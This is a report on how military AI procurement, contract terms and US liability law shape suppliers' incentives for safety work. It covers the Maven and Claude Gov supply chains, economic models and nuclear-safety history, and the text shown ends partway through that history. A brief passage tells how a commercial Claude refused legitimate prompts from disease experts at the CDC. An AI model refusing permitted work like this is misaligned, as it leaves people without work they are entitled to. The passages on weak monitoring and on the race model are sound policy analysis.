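# Commercial incentives for safety work in military AI procurement

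## How do armed forces buy AI, and what counts as safety work?

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence mostly from private companies, and the terms of purchase give those companies commercial reasons to do some kinds of work and neglect others. Safety work is research, engineering and testing meant to stop an AI system from causing harm that its users or the public did not accept. A defence ministry can encourage safety work by asking for it, testing for it and paying for it, or discourage it by preferring suppliers who deliver sooner or attach fewer conditions.

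Armed forces have little choice but to deal with industry. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

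### From a military need to a fielded system

One example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that gathers drone video, satellite images and other intelligence onto one map, marks possible targets and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. It began because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2017 Pentagon leaders started Project Maven to apply AI to the problem. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main industry partner.

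Senior officials defined that first need, and soldiers then changed it. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tried the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, with company engineers working beside the troops, and helped turn it from an intelligence tool into one for directing artillery. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the corps matched the best artillery-firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. The study's headline results are about efficiency and headcount rather than error rates.

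Once officials know what they want, they invite offers. Ordinary federal contracts follow a long rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and officials at another department told GAO that such contracts can take two years to award. The main alternative is the other transaction agreement, a flexible contract, often used for prototypes, that is exempt from many of those rules. Pentagon spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a critical report from the Brennan Center for Justice (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the department to buy software by default through either other transactions or a "commercial solutions opening", a simplified competition for commercial technology.

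The Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with technology companies, combines the two. Its *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026) sets out the steps. Officials post an "area of interest", a deliberately broad description of a problem, and companies answer with a brief of about five pages. Officials invite some of the companies to pitch, then invite some of those to write a full proposal. They judge the pitches on relevance, technical merit, the company's viability, novelty, price, schedule and data rights. Safety is not a separate criterion, though technical merit could cover it and officials may add criteria for a particular project.

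Only the Agreements Officer can bind the government. Companies may propose their own licence terms, and the Defense Innovation Unit tells applicants that almost every aspect of the agreement is negotiable. A supplier's limits on use are therefore written into the agreement or dropped during this negotiation.

When the prototype work ends, the program manager and the Agreements Officer decide in writing whether it succeeded. Under the Defense Innovation Unit rules, it can succeed by meeting its key technical goals, by satisfying the metrics in the agreement, or by producing an especially favourable or unexpected result. If the prototype succeeded, the government may negotiate a production contract without further competition. So if the prototype agreement includes no safety measure, there may be no later competition that a rival could win by offering one.

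Maven's managers took a similar approach, giving several vendors relatively small contracts and testing their products before committing to larger ones. But the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements for the models before awarding follow-on contracts.

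After a contract is signed, the military checks whether the software works and is fit for use before putting it into service, a process called test and evaluation. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering describes a sequence of company tests, government development tests, a system safety assessment, security certification and operational tests, all of which "inform the decision authorities", meaning that testers advise the officials who decide. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and autonomous weapons may need a separate review by senior officials. However, federal standards officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist.

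An authorising official must also grant "authority to operate", the permission to run software on military networks. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called this a clear bottleneck. Stanley said that choosing a vendor can now take days, but the whole process from announcement to authority to operate could take 18 months. His office is trying to shorten every part of it.

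Maven went through these stages out of order. Commands were already using the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran when, on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, meaning a long-term programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. The new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", he wrote in a memo quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Feinberg also moved the authorising official's role from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the contracts to an existing Army agreement. A former senior defence official, speaking anonymously, told DefenseScoop that such a fast rollout had probably left security flaws, but did not identify a particular one.

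Emelia Probasco, a CSET researcher, argued in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven succeeded because it had very little structure, and that it would not have grown as it did if it had become a program of record earlier. But she said this also meant the armed services had not organised formal training, since they tend to take up training and maintenance only once a system is a program of record.

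Updates are the last stage, and they continue while the system is in use. Stanley prefers licences to ownership because the Pentagon and its suppliers can keep changing the software during the licence period. Large language models, which generate text and code in response to written prompts, are updated differently from ordinary software. The developer trains a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon controls when the replacement goes into use. Even an unchanged model can become less reliable, because the places, equipment and tactics it encounters may come to differ from those in its training data. Someone therefore has to keep testing it after delivery, which may not happen if the contract does not assign that job.

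### From the developer to the soldier

Several organisations stand between the company that trains a model and the person who uses it. Claude, a language model trained and supplied by the AI company Anthropic, reached Maven through such a chain. Cloud companies such as Amazon host models on servers approved for government work. Palantir, the prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract and brings in parts or software from others), connected Claude to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. An officer who asked Maven a question in plain English was using Anthropic's model through Palantir's interface, and did not have to deal with Anthropic.

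In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's AI office listed several platforms besides Maven through which staff could use commercial models (CDAO, 2025). Staff had far less choice on classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models there, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that connecting others took a lot of work. The Pentagon was "single-threaded on one vendor", as CSIS quotes him, which gave that vendor a strong position. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have since agreed to supply models for classified networks too.

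The developer at the start of this supply chain may know very little about how its model is used at the end. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the clearest account. It was issued on 27 August in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon excluded it from defence work. The court found that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends once it has provided the model to the department or a prime contractor. Anthropic cannot read military users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not rebut it.

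Developers understand their models but don't see the missions, and the military, which does see them, may know rather little about the models. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit began asking vendors to fill in worksheets on how they prevented manipulation of their models and evaluated their performance. According to Toh and Ayoub, a review the next year found that vendors often left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon depended on them to monitor themselves.

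### What safety work covers

Five kinds of work fall under the heading, and they differ a good deal in who wants them.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly in the conditions where people will use it. Toh and Ayoub note that image-recognition software can be close to perfect on clear footage but much worse on grainy or badly lit pictures, which are common on a battlefield.

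Controllability is how far authorised people can direct, correct and stop a system. The US Navy had a controllability problem during an exercise off California. It struggled to coordinate one company's drone boats, which ran autonomy software from another company, Anduril, and had to call a safety stand-down. Anduril says it later fixed the fault.

Security means keeping enemies and intruders from stealing, jamming or tampering with a system. Drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, for example, proved vulnerable to jamming.

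Alignment training makes a model follow intended goals and values, including those about when to decline a request. A usage policy is a set of contract terms stating what a customer may not do with the model, and it does not change the model itself.

The Pentagon's test guidance focuses on the first two of these. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for tests of how people and machines work together, of unexpected behaviour and of "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on a system about as much as they should. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act with few or no human operators. Issuing guidance takes less effort than enforcing it, but the guidance shows that military officials see these problems as their responsibility.

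The five kinds of work reflect two ideas of safety. A system can be safe because it does what its operator intends, or because it refuses to do what its maker considers harmful. An armed force has good reason to want the first, since a weapon that carries out an order wrongly endangers its own troops first. It may well see the second as a defect, because a model that refuses in the middle of an operation has failed from the user's point of view. Hegseth has also objected on constitutional grounds, writing that the fate of the armed forces belongs to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Makers reply that operators can intend harmful things that the law may not yet forbid. Anthropic made a similar argument about surveillance of Americans, saying that AI makes possible what existing law was not written to address.

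A refusal can also be a mistake. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A limit that may make sense for the general public was getting in the way of disease experts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

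In practice the two ideas are hard to separate. The same alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions and to decline some of them, so a customer cannot easily buy one without the other. A limit on use may also rest on a claim about reliability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. No armed force wants an unreliable weapon, so the disagreement in that case is over who judges reliability, the company that knows how its model fails or the military that knows the mission and runs its own tests.

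### Three layers of protection in Claude

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude and compared them with Claude Gov, the version national security customers have used through partner platforms since March 2025.

The first layer is alignment training. The court said only that "some" of the three layers exist in Claude Gov, and it did not explain how the two versions' training differs. Because training shapes the model itself, its effects remain when Claude Gov runs on a classified network. Only this layer can make the model decline a request on a system Anthropic cannot access.

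The second layer is real-time safeguards, software that checks for activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a reduced form of this, a monitor that scores prompts for risk and records the scores. The monitor cannot block anything or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The third is the usage policy. The version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted by January 2026 was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and certain kinds of intelligence collection, and it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. If a user broke the terms, the company would probably learn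 of it only from Palantir, the Pentagon or the press.

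## In theory, would a military customer pay for safety?

An armed force has a stronger reason than most customers to want products that work, because failures often hurt its own people first. Economists who study contracts would still expect it to get less safety than it wants, because suppliers focus on what the customer can see and reward. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what the buyer can measure and who pays after an accident.

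### Why an armed force would want safe AI

Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that military demand for safety is strong. He oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's autonomous weapons policy under President Biden, so he is partly defending a system he helped build. "Weapons that are not reliable or aren't safe by definition don't work well," he told the podcaster Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz thinks commanders and operators have a strong incentive to get their equipment right because their lives depend on it.

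Military customers also have to plan around what a weapon will do, and they answer for the result. Horowitz regards armed forces as fairly conservative about weapons. He is not much worried about an American drone swarm going out of control, because a responsible person would have to activate it and would be accountable if it failed. He also finds it hard to imagine an autonomous weapon that runs on a large language model passing the Pentagon's own review. If he is right, the military shows its demand for safety by not buying unsafe products, and suppliers notice the lost sales.

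A government also has buying power because it is often the only customer for a fighter jet or a submarine, a position economists call monopsony. It can write safety into the specification, and a supplier that dislikes the terms has nowhere else to sell. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) list procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as four market mechanisms that could make AI developers more careful. They argue that such mechanisms are self-enforcing because they direct money.

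The Pentagon has less leverage over developers of language models than over submarine builders, because developers of general-purpose models have many other customers and can turn down a demanding one. While Anthropic was the only leading developer on classified networks, the Pentagon's technology chief complained of depending on it. More suppliers give the Pentagon more leverage, but it can use that leverage to ask for fewer restrictions as easily as for more safety.

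Horowitz's reasoning works best for a weapon whose failures are obvious and harm the person using it. Even then, he requires a new system to be at least as good as existing weapons, which can be crude. A radar-guided missile of the 1980s flies some distance, switches on its seeker and destroys the radar it detects. Nobody supervises it after launch, and the radar might be on top of a hospital. Armed forces have accepted such weapons for decades because earlier weapons were far less accurate.

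A newer case is Ukraine, where Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Some Ukrainian drones can now complete the last kilometre alone because of this, using software trained to recognise permitted targets. Operators may still prefer a drone that sometimes picks the wrong target to one that never arrives. They want the drone to be safe, but probably not if that makes it miss its target.

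Commanders also need to know how reliable a system is before they can demand more reliability. Horowitz concedes that it is hard to work out how to test large language models for safety-critical uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he describes a life cycle in which users can trust a technology too much and later, once it has improved, too little. A customer in the overconfident phase will not pay for safety it thinks it already has. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, another analyst of military technology, warned in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that the limits of machine learning could raise the risk of inadvertent conflict. Such conflicts are rare enough that few commanders would learn about the danger from experience.

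Horowitz's most damaging concession is that senior leaders do not necessarily have the training, standard procedures and personal danger that discipline how troops in the field use AI. He worries more about a poorly informed official trusting a dashboard such as Maven than about autonomous weapons. Trusting an algorithm more than its reliability warrants is called automation bias. A general who acts on a bad summary is usually far from the consequences, and nobody may ever trace the mistake to the model. Claude was added to Maven as an aid to analysis, so the argument from self-preservation is weakest for the kind of product that commercial AI developers have actually supplied.

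The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* goes further and says there is a lack of evidence that AI-enabled military systems meet even rudimentary safety engineering principles. This suggests that commanders' interest in safety has not produced much evidence for outsiders to inspect. It does not show that the systems are unsafe, because the institute is a critic of military AI and some of the relevant evidence is presumably classified.

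### Why it might not pay

A buyer who wants safety may be unable to tell whether a system is safe. An exercise can quickly show whether a targeting tool saves time, but detecting rare failures takes far more testing. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. Those trials must resemble real use, and testers may have to start again when the model is updated.

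If the buyer cannot tell a careful supplier from a careless one, it will offer both the same price. The careful supplier has higher costs, so it may lose the contract or stop being careful. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Toh and Ayoub reported that the Pentagon depends on vendors to monitor themselves. This puts it in a similar position to the car buyers.

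Buyers sometimes fail to specify even the quality they care about most. In 2018 the Army ordered a mixed-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, from Microsoft. *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?* (Skubisz-Gonzalez, 2025) describes a 2022 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that the Army's only test of whether the headset was good enough was whether soldiers accepted it, yet the product description contained no measure of acceptance. The auditors warned that this put the $21.88 billion programme at risk.

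Some of the harm falls on people outside the contract altogether. Moreira Tomei and colleagues treat AI risk as a market failure, in which firms neither measure their own risks properly nor pay for the harm they do to others. They express an investor's view of an AI project with a simple formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here RAV is the project's value after adjusting for risk, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much the return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. A project with an expected return of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 is worth 8 to an investor whose λ is 0.5, but only 4 to one whose λ is 1.5. During a wave of enthusiasm for AI, λ tends to fall and riskier projects look more attractive. But the death of a foreign civilian affects neither term unless a court, a customer or public anger makes it cost the firm money, so even an investor who is cautious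 about financial risk can ignore it.

Pressure for speed further weakens the incentive to pay for safety. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre warned that countries that believed they were in a race might cut corners on testing, though he denied that the competition in military AI was an arms race, since spending was nowhere near large enough. An official who delays a system faces the consequences now, while an accident may happen years later, under somebody else. This difference in timing is enough to make officials favour speed even if they all sincerely prefer safe equipment.

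### A supplier with two jobs

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard account of what happens when a buyer can measure only part of what it wants. Economists call the party that pays the principal and the party that does the work the agent. In earlier models, payment by results mainly spread risk and encouraged effort. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that an agent with several tasks also decides how to divide its effort, so a bonus for one task can draw effort away from another. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

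In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the principal sees only a noisy measure of the results. Suppose the principal cannot measure the second task at all and the agent would do some of each task anyway. The best bonus rate for the first task is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of slightly more effort on each task. C₂₂ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder the second task gets as the agent works more on the first. If the two tasks compete for the same engineers, C₁₂ is positive and the principal should pay a smaller bonus, or possibly none, for the task it can measure. Strong rewards for speed can therefore be a mistake even for a buyer that values speed highly.

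In a hypothetical military contract, a supplier divides its effort between performance, p, and safety, s. Its cost is (p + s)²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The Pentagon pays 10 for each unit of performance and 15 for each unit of safety it can verify, so it evidently cares about safety.

Now suppose the Pentagon can verify only half of the safety work. The supplier then expects 7.5 for each unit of safety and 10 for each unit of performance. Because its costs depend only on total effort, the supplier puts everything into performance, and the Pentagon gets no safety work despite offering a premium for it. The supplier stops at 10 units, where one more would cost as much as it earns, and makes a profit of 50. It would choose safety only if 15 times the verifiable share were greater than 10, so the Pentagon would have to be able to verify more than two thirds of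 the safety work.

Increasing the reward for performance to 12 would raise that threshold to 80 percent. Lowering it to 7 would make the supplier switch to safety even at half verifiability, though its total effort would fall from 10 units to 7.5. This illustrates Holmström and Milgrom's point that a buyer that cannot measure safety better can get more of it by paying less for everything else.

Liability gives the supplier a second reason to care. Suppose each unit of safety prevents 8 in expected accident losses, and the supplier has to bear some share of those losses. At half verifiability, safety is now worth 7.5 plus 8 times that share. It beats performance once the supplier bears more than 31.25 percent of the losses. The better the buyer's tests, the less liability it takes:

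| Safety the buyer can verify | Payment per unit of safety | Share of accident losses needed to make safety win |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | Even 100% is not enough |
| 25% | 3.75 | More than 78% |
| 50% | 7.5 | More than 31% |
| 60% | 9 | More than 12.5% |
| 70% | 10.5 | None |

The sudden switch from no safety to nothing but safety should not be taken literally, because it comes from writing the cost as (p + s)²/2, which makes the two kinds of work perfect substitutes. If the cost were (p² + s²)/2, the cost of each task would not depend on the other, and at half verifiability the supplier would do 10 units of performance and 7.5 of safety. An intermediate version, (p² + s²)/2 + kps, uses k to set how strongly the tasks compete. With k at 0.5, the supplier does about 8.3 units of performance and 3.3 of safety, and safety disappears once k reaches 0.75. In these versions, weak measurement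 always reduces safety work but eliminates it only when the tasks compete closely.

Safety work and performance work need not compete. Making an image-recognition system work in bad light improves both reliability and performance, and in that case k might even be negative, meaning that each kind of work makes the other cheaper. Horowitz's argument is most persuasive in cases like this. It is less persuasive for extra months spent looking for rare failures, because they delay delivery and the customer may never see what they prevented.

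The example applies least well to refusals. If a military customer regards a model's refusals as defects, it will pay less for a model that refuses. Better measurement then leads the supplier to reduce refusals, because the customer can penalise every one it finds. More testing would improve the safety work that the buyer wants but might reduce the work that only the supplier or the public wants.

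### Who pays for an accident under US law

The share of accident losses a supplier bears depends on who was harmed and what the government ordered. Service members, outsiders such as civilians, and the government itself may each suffer losses.

Injured service members usually cannot sue the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the United States for negligence, but in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court excluded injuries that arise from activity "incident to" military service. Lower courts have read this exclusion broadly. In *Beck v. United States*, a federal employee distracted by her phone hit and killed an off-duty Air Force sergeant who was riding home for lunch. The lower courts dismissed his widow's suit under *Feres*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in 2025.

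Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to take the case and has long called for the Court to overrule *Feres*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that the doctrine was hard to justify but said that changing it was up to Congress. Injuries still cost the government money because it pays disability and death benefits, but the doctrine removes one of the usual ways a careless buyer would pay for choosing dangerous equipment.

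*Feres* protects the government, so the manufacturer is the obvious one to sue. The Supreme Court limited those suits too, in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards and so would not work against the water pressure. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict.

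The Supreme Court agreed that federal law could protect a contractor from such a claim. Under what lawyers call the government contractor defence, state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment when:

1. the government approved "reasonably precise specifications";
2. the product matched them; and
3. the supplier told officials about any dangers that it knew of and they did not.

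Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that choosing a military design involves a "trade-off between greater safety and greater combat effectiveness", and that juries should not second-guess the officials who make that trade-off. He also argued that contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk of lawsuits, so the government would ultimately pay.

Liability can still give suppliers a reason to improve safety even when they pass its cost on to the government through higher prices. If every supplier includes its expected accident costs in a fixed price, one with a safer design can underbid the others or charge the same price and keep the savings. The incentive disappears if the government reimburses each supplier for its actual accident costs.

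The third condition exists so that a manufacturer does not gain by hiding a known danger. It does less to discourage ignorance, because a supplier has to pass on only the risks it knows about, and one that never ran a difficult test has no bad result to report. This could matter a good deal for AI, where many failures are found only when somebody looks for them.

*Boyle* does not protect everything that a contractor sells to the military. Scalia wrote that if an officer orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. The Supreme Court stressed those limits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan set off a suicide bomb at the base, and an injured soldier sued Fluor for negligent supervision. The justices held, six to three,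 that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing at issue. Contractors are generally not protected when they sell a stock model or when the specifications don't cover the alleged defect.

The three dissenters thought such suits would interfere with the government's ability to wage war. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor … Are Not Preempted* (2026) summarises their worries about sensitive documents and testimony, and about contractors becoming reluctant to support combat operations. It also notes that Congress could pass a law to protect contractors more broadly.

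Neither case involved software. An off-the-shelf language model looks similar to the stock helicopter, since the developer decides how to train it and the Pentagon buys the result. A version made for national security customers is harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that the government approved the design by testing it, but under *Boyle* an official must have considered the particular feature that caused the harm. Running prompts through a model might not meet that requirement.

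Before *Hencely*, Skubisz-Gonzalez argued that the Army's headset might fall outside the defence because its specifications were so vague. The same could be true of many experimental AI projects. If a buyer writes precise safety requirements, a supplier that meets them may therefore escape liability. This is sensible if the requirements are good, since the contract already rewards the safety work, but if they are precise and mistaken, the supplier has little financial reason to go beyond them.

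Even where contractors can be held liable in theory, an injured person may have little chance of winning. Skubisz-Gonzalez notes that secrecy and the need for government witnesses can keep plaintiffs from learning what went wrong or which company caused it. Microsoft made the headset's hardware, and Anduril took over the contract in April 2025 and works on the software, so it could be hard to determine which company is responsible for a failure involving both. An AI system may also involve a model developer, a cloud provider and a prime contractor. If an officer reviewed the output and ordered the strike, each company could also argue that the military's own decision caused the injury, and *Hencely* leaves some room for that argument. Civilians abroad are in an even weaker position, because the Tort Claims Act bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime or that arise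 in a foreign country.

A contract can also move losses directly to the government. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), the government promises to cover a contractor's uninsured losses from risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". This includes outsiders' claims for death, injury and property damage. If the contractor's senior officials caused the loss through wilful misconduct, the clause withdraws cover for the government's claims and for damage to the contractor's property, but not for outsiders' claims. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* allows similar promises in military research contracts. An AI supplier gets this protection only if government officials agree to put it in the contract and define the risk.

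The rules on government property protect AI suppliers less. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Liability for Loss of or Damage to Property of the Government*, the government generally acts as a "self-insurer" after it accepts a product and absorbs the loss if a defect damages its other property. But that policy does not apply to commercial products or to contracts for information technology, so if a faulty model wrecked a drone, the supplier's liability would depend mostly on the contract. Commercial software licences often cap what the seller has to pay.

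These factors are hard to reduce to a single percentage for the worked example, because a supplier's share of the losses depends on the kind of accident. It could be high where an off-the-shelf product injures an American who can prove the cause, and close to zero where a classified system kills somebody overseas. Buyers also have the least reason to demand safety measures against the second kind of accident.

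### When suppliers race

So far the supplier has made its choice alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

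A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 is just as happy for the rival to win, while a team with e = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below s − 0.3, and its expected payoff then equals that lower safety level. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader therefore stays ahead as long as s − 0.3 is no greater than s(1 − e), which means s can be no greater than 0.3/e. When e is 1, the highest safety level that keeps the leader ahead is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. When e is 0.5, that level rises to 0.6 and the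 chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

Extra teams generally increase the danger because they tend to shrink the gap between first and second place. If capabilities fall evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is about 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger rises when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, it also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut its safety margin.

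Some features of military procurement resemble this race. A company with a successful prototype can win a production contract without further competition, so being first may be worth a lot. Commercial suppliers can also care strongly about losing, because a rival's success brings them no revenue.

In other ways, the model fits military procurement poorly. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI developers in July 2025, so there was more than one winner, and a company that loses one contract can bid for the next. Suppliers that expect to bid again have a reputation to protect, unlike teams in a single race. But a disaster in the model ruins everyone, including the team that caused it, while a supplier whose product kills civilians abroad may lose very little. A supplier with a comfortable lead could also use it to raise profits, whereas the model's leading team would use it to be safer.

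Military procurement differs from a race for transformative AI mainly because it has a customer. A defence ministry can refuse any product below a minimum level of safety, so that no supplier gains by going lower. This works only if the ministry can measure safety well enough to enforce the minimum, and keeps enforcing it when the fastest product falls short.

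## Has military buying created demand for safer technology before?

The Pentagon has set minimum safety and security standards before but has not always kept to them. The best-documented examples are nuclear weapons from the 1960s to 1990 and secure computers in the 1980s and 1990s. A third case, the Patriot air defence system, shows what can happen when a known weakness goes unfixed.

### Nuclear weapons

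According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. These demands conflict, because a switch that blocks an accidental explosion can also jam and block an intended one.

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico designed many of those switches. The lab worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that paid for the weapons, while the armed services decided what they needed. William Stevens's *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) is a detailed inside history. Stevens ran Sandia's nuclear safety department and took part in many of the disputes, so it largely gives Sandia's side.

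An early dispute concerned permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without authority. By 1960 Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented a switch that sat inside a weapon and closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. That December Harold Agnew, a scientist at Los Alamos, went on a tour with members of Congress worried about who really had custody of American weapons in NATO countries. Agnew realised that the switch could work as a lock.

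Many officers did not think nuclear weapons needed locks. Some official studies in 1961 recommended no new hardware, on the grounds that ordinary security was enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. President Kennedy overruled these objections in June 1962 and ordered locks for all US nuclear weapons that supported NATO. The Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work. Some officers resented civilians for forcing the locks on them and thought unreliable hardware endangered their missions. They had some reason to worry, since the early batteries and chargers did develop faults.

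Sandia kept these locks separate from the devices that prevent accidents, and gave the two jobs to different teams. A lock should release soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready, but a safety switch should keep the circuit broken as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. Combining the two devices would have meant giving up some readiness or safety.

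Accident prevention took much longer. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. Neither exploded, but the physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion in one of them. According to Stevens, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made such bombs respond better in a crash. The Air Force was to install it as a kit, but these bombs did not have it yet. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that the services installed safety modifications promptly.

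Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium. In March 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set the maximum allowed risk of premature detonation at one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident.

Nobody could prove this by trial and error, since 95 percent confidence in even the second limit would have required about three million simulated accidents without a detonation. Sandia's answer was to design weapons whose behaviour in an accident engineers could predict:

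- A barrier isolates the detonators from stray electricity.
- Switches called strong links let power through the barrier only after receiving a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- Weak links are essential parts that fail early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the barrier does.

Jason Weaver, a Sandia engineer, writes that such passive features let designers claim safety levels such as one in a billion without underground nuclear tests. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) attributes the need for this approach to lessons from accidents, incidents and tests.

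Sandia called the design "enhanced nuclear detonation safety," and by about 1972 it was standard for new weapons. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, refused to approve new bombs and warheads without it.

Peurifoy had no such power over weapons the services already owned. He wanted to modify or retire the older bombs that aircraft carried on alert, but his own managers were the first to stop him. At a meeting in February 1974, two Sandia vice presidents argued that modifying the bombs would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace them anyway, and that the money should go to research. That November his superior, Glenn Fowler, put the concerns in a formal letter to Washington. Fowler asked the government to modify or retire seven types of weapon, replace four others, and keep them off alert in the meantime unless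 national security absolutely required it.

Officials responded with what Stevens calls "mostly delaying actions in the guise of requiring detailed safety studies". Sandia staff had briefed about 2,200 people by mid-1985, some 800 of them from outside the laboratory. In 1979 the Pentagon endorsed the goal of a safer stockpile in principle but accepted only two of the modification programmes the Department of Energy had proposed. It wanted more studies of ten other weapon systems and excluded another 17.

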